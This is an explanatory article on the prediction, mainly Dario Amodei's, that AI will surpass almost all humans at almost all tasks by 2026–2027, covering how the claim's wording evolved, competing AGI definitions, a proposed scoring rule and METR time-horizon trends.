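# The claim that AI will outperform almost all humans at almost all tasks in 2026 or 2027

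## What the claim says and where it came from

Some heads of AI companies have predicted that AI systems will be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in 2026 or 2027. The prediction is most closely associated with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. The best-known written version of the claim dates from 29 January 2025, when Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, forecast AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" and called it "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Amodei, Anthropic and the press have worded the claim more or less firmly at different times, which affects how it should be judged. If such AI arrives in 2029, a prediction that it *will* arrive by 2027 would be wrong, but a prediction that it *could* would not.

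The systems in question are language models. Companies train them on large amounts of text, and often on images and code, to produce answers and actions. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with one another or with people.

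Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common usage in which AGI is approximately human-level across a wide range of domains, while superintelligence exceeds humans in practically all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The systems of October 2025 solved roughly half of these often simple tests. The 2026–2027 claim sets a considerably higher standard than a well-educated adult. It is close to the common definition of superintelligence, except that it covers only "almost all" humans and "almost all" tasks.

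Amodei dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction associations. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the term "powerful AI" instead, meaning roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks through any digital interface. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that recurs in nearly everything he and Anthropic have published about when such AI will arrive.

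A median forecast is the date a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen before or after. Amodei has seldom given one. "As early as 2026" gives the earliest date he thought possible, but it is easy to mistake that for his median.

### Older definitions

The idea of a machine that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks is much older than Anthropic. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

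Good's standard was a machine that outperforms the cleverest person alive at every intellectual activity. OpenAI's charter requires only that AI outperform humans at most paid work, and it doesn't specify which humans. Amodei's wording allows for a few exceptional people and a few difficult activities, but it covers "things" in general, not just paid work. It also includes a date, unlike Bostrom's definition and the charter.

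### From "well educated" to "almost all humans"

In August 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when something like human-level AI would arrive. According to Patel's transcript, Amodei said it depends on the threshold. He chose a modest one, a model that seems "basically like a generally well educated human" after an hour's conversation, and thought it could be reached in two or three years, between August 2025 and August 2026. For harder thresholds, such as AI taking over most AI research or seriously changing the economy, he said it gets "a little murky", although a few minutes earlier he had suspected they would all come within a few years.

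Patel asked how a model could pass for an educated person and still not replace one. Amodei gave two answers. First, an assistant that beats the average person at every task adds little to AI research if the thousand best researchers are still better. Second, companies need time to fit even a good new tool into their work. Both answers imply that we can infer little about jobs from a forecast about conversation. By the next autumn, Amodei was using a much higher standard.

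*Machines of Loving Grace* discusses the timing of powerful AI in a single sentence. Amodei wrote that it "could come as early as 2026", though there were also ways it "could take much longer". He gave no probability or latest date. For the rest of the essay, he assumed that powerful AI would come reasonably soon and wrote about the five to ten years after it arrives.

Amodei gave the two years together a month later, in a November 2024 interview, this time with a reason. He said models had climbed from high-school level to undergraduate level in successive years and were now starting to reach PhD level. According to Coinlive, which relayed a Cointelegraph report, he said that "if you believe in the straight-line extrapolation", AI gets there in 2026 or 2027, perhaps with slight delays. He also named things that could hold it up, including a shortage of training data, limits on the size of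 computer clusters, and a conflict that disrupts chip production. The date was therefore conditional from the start, and it rests on treating school levels as evenly spaced steps and extending the line, which gives little more than a rough guess.

The claim's two uses of "almost" date from 21 January 2025, when Amodei spoke to the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the passage that Windows Central quoted, he first spoke of AI systems "better than humans at almost everything", then corrected this to "almost all humans at almost everything". He was unsure when this would happen, saying "I don't know if it'll be 2027", and thought it could plausibly take longer, but not much longer. He also said that AI would eventually be better than all humans at everything, including robotics.

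Journalists interpreted that differently. The headline of TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'* ended with "in just 3 years". The headline of the Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* ended with "Shortly After 2027". Both timelines extend into 2028, and the Ars Technica version, taken literally, puts the event outside the period people now associate with Amodei.

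Eight days after Davos, Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had just shaken American technology shares. He no longer expressed doubt about 2027. AI of this kind, he wrote, would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely" to arrive in 2026–2027. He argued that DeepSeek did not change this estimate because its low costs fit a trend he had already counted on, in which the cost of a given level of ability fell perhaps fourfold a year.

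"Most likely" can mean that Amodei put the chance above one half, or only that he thought no other two-year period was more likely, which is compatible with a chance of 35 or 40%. He gives no number in the essay. He does use the word "definitely" nearby, but about the chips that American companies would have by then. The forecast was a supporting remark in his argument for keeping advanced chips out of China, and the CNBC report that NBC DFW carried led with China and export controls.

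A stronger version of the claim also circulates, that AI will be "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all tasks". This is best treated as a paraphrase, because Amodei's own sentence doesn't include "substantially" and has "things" instead of "tasks". Lockwood, a researcher who keeps a dated list of such predictions, copied the DeepSeek sentence verbatim. "Tasks" is a fair rendering and easier to test, but "substantially" makes the claim stronger, and nobody should hold Amodei to it.

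### How "could" became "will"

Anthropic's corporate statements followed within weeks. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the company wrote that "possibly by 2026 or 2027" the abilities of AI systems would be like "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people". It added in brackets "and almost certainly no later than 2030", a limit missing from the earlier statements. The company stated the near date less firmly than the DeepSeek essay did, but the outer limit very firmly, so 2030 is probably the better guide to what Anthropic was committed to in early 2025.

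On 6 March 2025, in response to a White House request for advice on an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the blog post announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This version replaced "could" with "will", dropped "as soon as", and changed the end of the period from some point in 2027 to early 2027. Anthropic also credited the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

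The definition had also become somewhat weaker, although the company made the prediction more confidently in the blog post. In the 2024 essay, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and uses a computer more skillfully than the most capable humans in the world. In the submission, it matches *or* exceeds Nobel Prize winners and can use the interfaces of digital work, with no standard of skill specified.

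The submission contains one unhedged prediction, near the beginning: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration". That administration's term ends in January 2029. The prediction is consistent with the softer wording later in the submission, because if powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 and will arrive by January 2029, the middle estimate is somewhere between those dates.

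The firm version of the claim spread the most. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, a newsletter summarising the companies' answers, quoted "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge". Nearly a year later, Patel told Amodei that Anthropic had predicted such systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei did not object. He restated his October 2024 essay more strongly, saying "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", although the essay does not contain that forecast. He called the prediction a hunch and added that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

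### The statements of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI, Amodei repeated the 2024 definition word for word and wrote that such AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out". He also said how likely he thought these timelines were, which he had not done in the earlier essays. He saw a "decent chance" of arrival within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. If the exponential trend of the past decade continued, which he said was not certain, he expected AI to be better than humans "at essentially everything" within a few years at most. He added in a footnote that his confidence in the trajectory had grown over time.

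One to two years from January 2026 is January 2027 to January 2028, so the period in which Amodei saw a decent chance was now almost entirely in 2027. In October 2024 his earliest date had been 2026, also a little over a year away, so the wait had barely shortened in fifteen months. This does not refute the forecast, because "as early as" was not a promise.

He gave numbers the next month in a second conversation with Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He left about 5% for upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and another 5% for trouble with work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the same conversation he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", so the exact value is unreliable. He also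 had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

This is the closest Amodei has come to a median forecast. Even odds of arrival within two years put the median at February 2028, and even odds within three years put it at February 2029, both after the end of 2027. By his own figures, the chance that the 2026–2027 claim would come true was somewhat below one half in February 2026. He also said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," and added that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

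The same month, at the AI summit in Delhi, he said the world was "increasingly close" to a country of geniuses, which he described as a set of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that can coordinate at superhuman speed. A system that outperforms six people in ten at six tasks in ten would be skilled enough to fit that description, but would fall far short of the "almost all" in the DeepSeek essay.

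Converted into calendar dates, the main statements look like this:

| Statement | Bar that AI would reach | Period | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 interview, Patel | a generally well educated human, over an hour's talk | August 2025 to August 2026 | "could" |
| October 2024 essay, Amodei | above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | 2026 at the earliest | "could" |
| January 2025, Davos, Windows Central | almost all humans at almost everything | 2027 or not much later | "I don't know" |
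| January 2025 essay, Amodei | almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "most likely" |
| February 2025, Paris, Anthropic | a new state of highly intelligent people | 2026 or 2027, at the latest 2030 | "possibly"; "almost certainly" |
| March 2025 submission, Anthropic | level with Nobel Prize winners or above | late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could" |
| March 2025 blog post, Anthropic | the same | late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect"; "will" |
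| January 2026 essay, Amodei | powerful AI as in 2024 | January 2027 to January 2028 | "decent chance" |
| February 2026 interview, Patel | a country of geniuses | February 2027 to February 2029 | about 50% |

The variation in firmness seems to be ordinary looseness in expressing a belief that Amodei has held fairly steadily since 2024, that powerful AI is probably a few years off at most and that 2026 or 2027 is a real possibility. Requests to governments don't explain it well. The DeepSeek essay and the blog post make such requests and are firm, but the Paris statement also called for policy, the submission was the most direct request of all, and both are hedged.

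### Musk, Altman and Suleyman

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has made a stronger claim and at first gave an earlier date. In March 2024 he wrote on X, his social network, that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "no later than next year". This moved his prediction to the same period as Amodei's, but "any human" includes the exceptional few whom Amodei's "almost all" leaves out.

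Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, often appears in the same list, but his statements fit it less well. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is early 2030. In January 2025 he said he was "confident we know how to build AGI", but gave no year for it. He came closest to the 2026–2027 claim in Delhi in February 2026, when he said that OpenAI might be only "a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", which points to 2028.

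Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. He was referring to work done at a computer by people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. His date is the most exact of the four, but his standard is in one way the lowest. AI would only have to do accountancy as well as an accountant, whereas Amodei's AI would have to do it better than nearly all accountants and also outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything else.

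### What the speakers stand to gain

All four men lead companies that sell AI or raise money to build it, and such a forecast helps with both. According to the Ars Technica report on Slashdot, Anthropic was negotiating to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion at the time of the Davos interview. In the February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei put the company's revenue at about $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9–10 billion for 2025. A valuation based on such growth depends on investors expecting it to continue. Anthropic's requests in its March 2025 submission also fit its commercial interests. It asked for tighter controls on chips for China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and for AI across the routine work of the federal government, which is a potential customer.

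Amodei is aware of the problem. He wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because it didn't want to seem to be making propaganda, and he added that too much "talking your book" is bad for the soul.

This interest gives Amodei a reason to predict powerful AI soon whether or not it is coming, so his prediction alone is weak evidence. The interest doesn't discredit the trends in cost and ability on which he bases the forecast, which other people can check. His position also gives him information that outsiders lack, so he may be right despite his interest. He wrote in January 2026 that his sense of the pace came partly from how unreleased models for the next few months were progressing.

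A company's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than what it publishes. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying every chip it could get if a country of geniuses was one to three years away. Amodei answered that a company has to order its data centres a year or two ahead. With revenue at about $10 billion a year and growing tenfold annually, he could in theory order enough computing power for revenue of $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He said he was mostly uncertain about how fast customers would adopt the technology, and more confident about the technology itself. But in his example, a company that had ordered for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the country of geniuses arrived a year later, in mid-2028. A company that plans for that delay is acting on something near the even odds Amodei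 gave in the interview, not on the "will emerge" in its own blog post.

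## What would count as the claim coming true

By September 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were claiming that AGI already existed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called that premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. If people can't agree on whether AGI exists today, they probably won't agree at the end of 2027 unless they decide beforehand what would count. Amodei's sentence avoids the term AGI, but "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" is nearly as open to interpretation.

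### Which humans, and which tasks

Read literally, "almost all humans" means almost everyone alive. That is a low standard for skilled work, which most people can't do at all. Fewer than one adult in a thousand reads X-rays for a living, so a system could read them worse than every radiologist and still outperform almost all humans.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone works in one of 1,000 equally sized occupations, and that an AI is worse at each occupation than everyone who practises it but better than everyone else. The AI would outperform 99.9% of people at any given job, and each person would outperform it only at their own job. Amodei's sentence would be literally true, but an employer who replaced any worker with this AI would get worse work.

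Amodei means more than that, since he compares powerful AI with Nobel Prize winners. The sensible comparison is with people who do the task for a living, but that could mean the median professional, someone near the top of the profession or the best in the world. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noted in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that AI often takes more than a year to get from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. The forecast covers only two years, so the choice of comparison alone could decide whether it comes true.

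The 2026–2027 claim is best limited to work that people can do through a computer. Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body, and at Davos he spoke of robotics as something that would come eventually. This limit is generous to him, because it leaves out most of farming, building and nursing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a stricter idea of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring physical intelligence as well as every human cognitive ability, up to inventing a theory like general relativity. A system could outperform every lawyer and programmer and still fail Hassabis's test because it can't play sports.

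The remaining tasks need weights. A simple count depends on how finely the work is divided, since answering a customer's email could count as one task or five. Weighting by hours favours the tasks people spend the most time on, while weighting by wages counts an hour of a lawyer's work as much as several hours of call-centre work. An AI that is excellent at law and poor on the telephone would score better by wages than by hours. Hours fit the claim better because it is about what people do, not what they are paid for it.

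### Better at what cost, and with how much help

Some definitions require AI only to be as good as humans, which is a weaker standard than being better. On some tasks, such as adding up a column of figures, a correct answer can't be improved on, so an AI that ties with careful accountants should pass.

Amodei's sentence also sets no limit on cost, so an AI that writes better contracts than almost any lawyer would meet it even at a hundred times the fee. It sets no standard for reliability either. A system that produces brilliant work on half its attempts and nonsense on the rest would pass if judged only on its best attempts, but probably not if an employer judged it on all of them. The sentence also leaves open how much preparation the AI can have. New employees need some explanation of how the office works, but if engineers have to spend a year adapting the AI to each task, much of the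 skill belongs to the engineers.

### The definitions that forecasters use

Amodei lists six properties of powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person working remotely can, such as ordering materials or directing experiments, and with more skill. It works alone for long periods but asks for clarification when a smart employee would. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing power used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

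Most of this goes beyond the 2026–2027 claim. A single slow copy of an AI that outperformed almost all humans at almost all tasks would make the claim true without being a country of geniuses.

Redwood Research translated the list into three abilities that outsiders could look for. The AI could do AI research with practically no human help, making progress at least about as fast as human labour does now. It could do practically all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields. And it could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood Research would count Anthropic's forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. The first should be the easiest to check, at least for employees of AI companies, because those companies will automate their own research as soon as they can.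 Other employers may take longer to give the AI the knowledge it needs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes this more exact with a thought experiment. An AI starts in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It is a TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

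The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the thresholds for LEAP's spring 2026 AGI question, which are the most exact of all. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article sets a higher standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, but it is vaguer and less useful.

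LEAP's 90% refers to the share of tasks AI can do within every occupation, while the AI Futures Project's 95% refers to the share of jobs AI can fully automate. An AI that does 90% of the tasks in every occupation may still be unable to do any job from start to finish, because each job includes a different 10% of tasks that it can't do.

LEAP's question also leaves the verdict to its members, and counts AGI as existing when more than half of them agree that it does. That gives a clear answer, but forecasters must then predict the panel's opinion of AI rather than AI's abilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises a different LEAP question, which asked what share of panellists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid". The post argues that it was a mistake to treat the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster could be quite sure what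 AI will be able to do in 2030 and still expect the panel to split 60 to 40 over whether to call the progress rapid.

Legg's "minimal AGI" only has to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, but it must handle almost all of them. "Full AGI" would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg would first test the system on a broad set of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams with full access to its inner workings would spend months looking for a weak point, and it would qualify if they found none. In an earlier interview, he told Patel that there might still be something the machine can't do, but if nobody can find it with some effort, the machine is an AGI for all practical purposes.

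METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the term AGI only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. *A Definition of AGI* instead scores ten mental abilities, such as reasoning, reading and writing, and visual processing, each worth 10%. According to the paper, the score doesn't directly predict automation, so it can't settle a claim about tasks.

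| Definition | People compared | How much the AI must do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, Amodei | Nobel Prize winners; for computer use, the most capable humans | most relevant fields; anything done through a computer | millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | top experts | 95% of US remote jobs, in full | three months' preparation; a limit on computing power |
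| LEAP's AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | commercially available; at most five times the cost of labour |
| AGI, METR | experts | the vast majority of non-physical work | includes projects lasting months |
| Minimal AGI, Legg in The Decoder | most people | all typical cognitive tasks | months of searching turn up no weak point |
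| AGI score, *A Definition of AGI* | a well-educated adult | ten mental abilities, equally weighted | none on cost or paid work |

LEAP's version is the closest to the 2026–2027 claim. It puts a number on both uses of "almost all" and compares AI with people who know the work.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Forecasts can depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. The AI Futures Project reports two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues. The median date for machines doing every possible task better than people, without human help, was 2047. The median date for every occupation becoming "fully automatable" was 2116.

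Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines do every possible task better than people, they also do every task in every occupation. The second event therefore can't come later than the first, but in the researchers' answers it comes 69 years later.

The gap more likely comes from what the words "task" and "occupation" bring to mind than from slow adoption, since "automatable" refers to what machines could do, not what employers have bought. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, like translating a page, while "occupation" suggests a job like surgeon or head teacher, with all its judgement and responsibility, and people naturally think of the hardest part. The order of the questions may have added to this, because respondents estimated dates for several particular occupations before reaching the question about all of them, so they already had difficult jobs in mind.

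Many respondents had probably also never worked out a consistent view. The AI Futures Project notes that answers changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked how likely an event was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. Wording had a smaller effect on other subjects. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues asked. A median date from such a survey therefore depends partly on the wording, and how it compares with Amodei's date depends on whether it is for tasks or for jobs.

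### One system under four readings

An invented example makes the differences concrete. Suppose that a claims handler at an insurance company has ten equally common tasks, and that an AI does each of them better than the following share of claims handlers:

| Task | AI does better than |
|---|---|
| Look up the terms of a policy | 99% |
| Summarise medical and police reports | 99% |
| Translate foreign documents | 99% |
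| Calculate payments | 98% |
| Write to customers | 97% |
| Notice missing documents | 96% |
| Prepare files for court | 95% |
| Explain decisions by telephone | 93% |
| Pick out suspicious claims | 91% |
| Apply lessons from earlier cases | 20% |

Whether this AI is "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" depends on the reading:

| Reading | Tasks needed | Tasks reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
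| Better than the median worker at most tasks | 6 | 9 | pass |
| Better than 90% of workers at 90% of tasks | 9 | 9 | pass |
| Better than 99% of workers at 90% of tasks | 9 | 3 | fail |
| Better than the median worker at every task | 10 | 9 | fail |

The AI narrowly passes under the 90/90 reading, which uses LEAP's numbers. The same AI could fail if the job's tasks were timed or divided differently. If applying earlier lessons took up a quarter of the working day instead of a tenth, the AI would reach the standard for only 75% of the hours and fail. It would also fail if that task were split in two, because it would then reach the standard on nine of eleven tasks, or 82%. If the calculation of payments were split instead, the AI would reach the standard on ten of eleven, or 91%, and pass by a wider margin.

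### How an average hides a weak task

On average, this AI does better than 89% of claims handlers, but that figure doesn't show that most of them are better at one of the tasks. The problem is clearer with success rates. Suppose settling a claim correctly requires getting ten steps right, and the AI gets each of the first nine right 99% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 91%, but if the steps are independent, it settles only about 18% of claims correctly (0.99⁹ × 0.2).

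*A Definition of AGI* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57% overall in 2025, but 0% for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system with full marks for everything else would score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned at work.

How much it matters that AI does a task badly depends on whether a person can take that task over. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks and the tenth is separate from the rest, one person can do the tenth for ten times as many cases, and the employer needs far fewer people. Learning from earlier cases is harder to separate, because it affects how a good claims handler does everything else, so somebody might have to check all of the AI's work. Even a large saving in one part of a job can have a modest effect on the whole. Redwood Research estimates that AI which made engineers effectively ten times faster might speed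 up AI progress by only about 70%. It also expects full automation to require many less common skills that most moderately long tasks don't need and that are particularly hard to teach to AI.

### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject ranking people and machines from less to more intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* they argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any way of combining these abilities into one number is arbitrary. For every plausible set of weights, another that is about as plausible gives a very different result. Humans aren't a neutral standard either, since we are good at seeing and grasping and bad at holding many things in mind at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel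 call AI a "strange" intelligence because it combines superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. On this view, a system that makes silly mistakes may still have outstanding general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't show that it can do much else.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs beyond human level to a theoretical endpoint. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no good answer to where on that continuum an AI passes "human level".

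Testing the 2026–2027 claim doesn't require a scale of how much intelligence each task takes. A judge can compare the AI with claims handlers at calculating payments, and separately with translators at translating. If the AI wins every comparison, it doesn't matter how the tasks are weighted.

The objection still has some merit when the AI wins most but not all of the comparisons, because "almost all tasks" then requires weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any weighting of goals and environments is neutral. But a forecast about human work can weight tasks by the hours people spend on them. Those hours are a fact about the economy, so using them doesn't require a neutral weighting or a theory of intelligence. Somebody still has to divide the work into tasks, but fixing the list before the test prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result. A careful judge would also repeat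 the calculation with tasks weighted by wages, and would be suspicious if the verdict changed.

### A scoring rule for the end of 2027

The following rule keeps LEAP's main thresholds but drops its requirements that the system be on sale and succeed in every occupation, because the claim includes neither.

1. **Date.** The system must exist by 31 December 2027, whether or not the public can use it. Judges may consider evidence about it that appears up to 30 June 2028.
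2. **Tasks.** The rule covers paid work that people can do through a computer. Judges take the tasks from an existing occupational list, such as the US government's O*NET database, and weight them by hours worked.
3. **People.** On each task, the AI must do better than 90% of the people who do it for a living, at their 2025 standard. A tie is enough where good workers already make practically no mistakes.
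4. **Conditions.** Failed attempts count. The AI gets the instructions and access that a new employee would get, and costs at most five times as much as the employee.
5. **Verdict.** The claim is true if the AI meets this standard for at least 90% of the hours. An AI that beats only the median professional for 90% of the hours has come close, but the claim is false.

Ninety per cent is a lenient reading of "almost all", which makes a negative result more informative, because an AI that falls short of 90% also falls short of 95% or 99%. The claim is about tasks, but judges should separately report how many whole jobs the AI could do, because people will want to know.

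Proving the claim true would take something close to testing an AI against professionals in every occupation, which nobody is likely to do. To prove it false, someone would only need to find a set of tasks that fills more than 10% of the hours and at which more than a tenth of professionals still match or beat the best AI. Legg's search for weak points is a good way to find such tasks, but the searchers would have to add up the hours, because a few embarrassing errors would not be enough to disprove the claim.

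A deliberate slowdown would make the claim harder to judge, and by autumn 2026 one was a real possibility. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay of 12 September: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He did not want to halt training. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express) reports that he hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, and that OpenAI had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

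The forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Amodei's January 2025 sentence has no such condition, so the claim is false if AI of this kind hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, whatever the reason.

Judges can still give a second verdict on whether Amodei was right about the speed of the technology. For this verdict, they should extend the deadline by any delay that companies or governments documented at the time. OpenAI's pause would add about two weeks, and a coordinated one-year slowdown would move the deadline to the end of 2028. A general appeal for caution would add no time. If it did, Amodei could excuse a missed forecast by pointing to his own essay.

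## The case for arrival by the end of 2027

At the start of December 2026, about thirteen months of the predicted period remain. People who think that is long enough argue roughly as follows:

1. AI systems improve steadily as companies train them more and with more computing power.
2. They improve at nearly every skill that anyone has found a way to measure.
3. They now help to build their own successors, so the improvement is speeding up.
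4. The best systems are already so capable that these trends only have to continue for a short time.

Few people dispute that AI keeps getting better at tasks with a clear score. People disagree mainly about how much AI speeds up its own development and whether progress on scored tasks carries over to the rest of office work.

### Steady gains from more computing power

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers including Amodei found that the prediction error falls in a regular way as computing power increases, provided that the model and its training data grow too. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, so ten times the computing power lowers the error by about 11%. Modest reductions in error have gone along with large gains in what models can do.

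Companies have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

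The improvement is also broad. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of the index's faster trend to early 2024. A company can train a model for one test, but that is less likely to explain a rise across 37. The index still omits any skill that has no benchmark.

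In Amodei's extrapolation from school levels, the working professional comes after the doctoral student. Exams test students for a few hours, but a professional may work on one project for months. To extend the extrapolation to professionals, forecasters therefore need a measure of how long a piece of work AI can handle.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely used measure of this kind. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first collects tasks whose results it can check. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR had to combine three benchmarks to cover both very weak and very strong models. The easiest tasks are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest are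 research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

Skilled people then do the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and for each system METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people about 12 hours. The AI may finish such a task in 20 minutes, or it may fail.

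The newsletter Understanding AI gives these 50% horizons for successive leading models:

| Model | Time a human programmer needs |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, in the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. METR's original estimate, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. The last two models in the table were released only six months apart, and the horizon doubled twice between them.

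Horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR measured a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer horizon is about eleven times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling in task length cuts the odds by about a third. If that pattern held for longer tasks, Opus 4.5 would complete a 40-hour task a little more than a fifth of the time.

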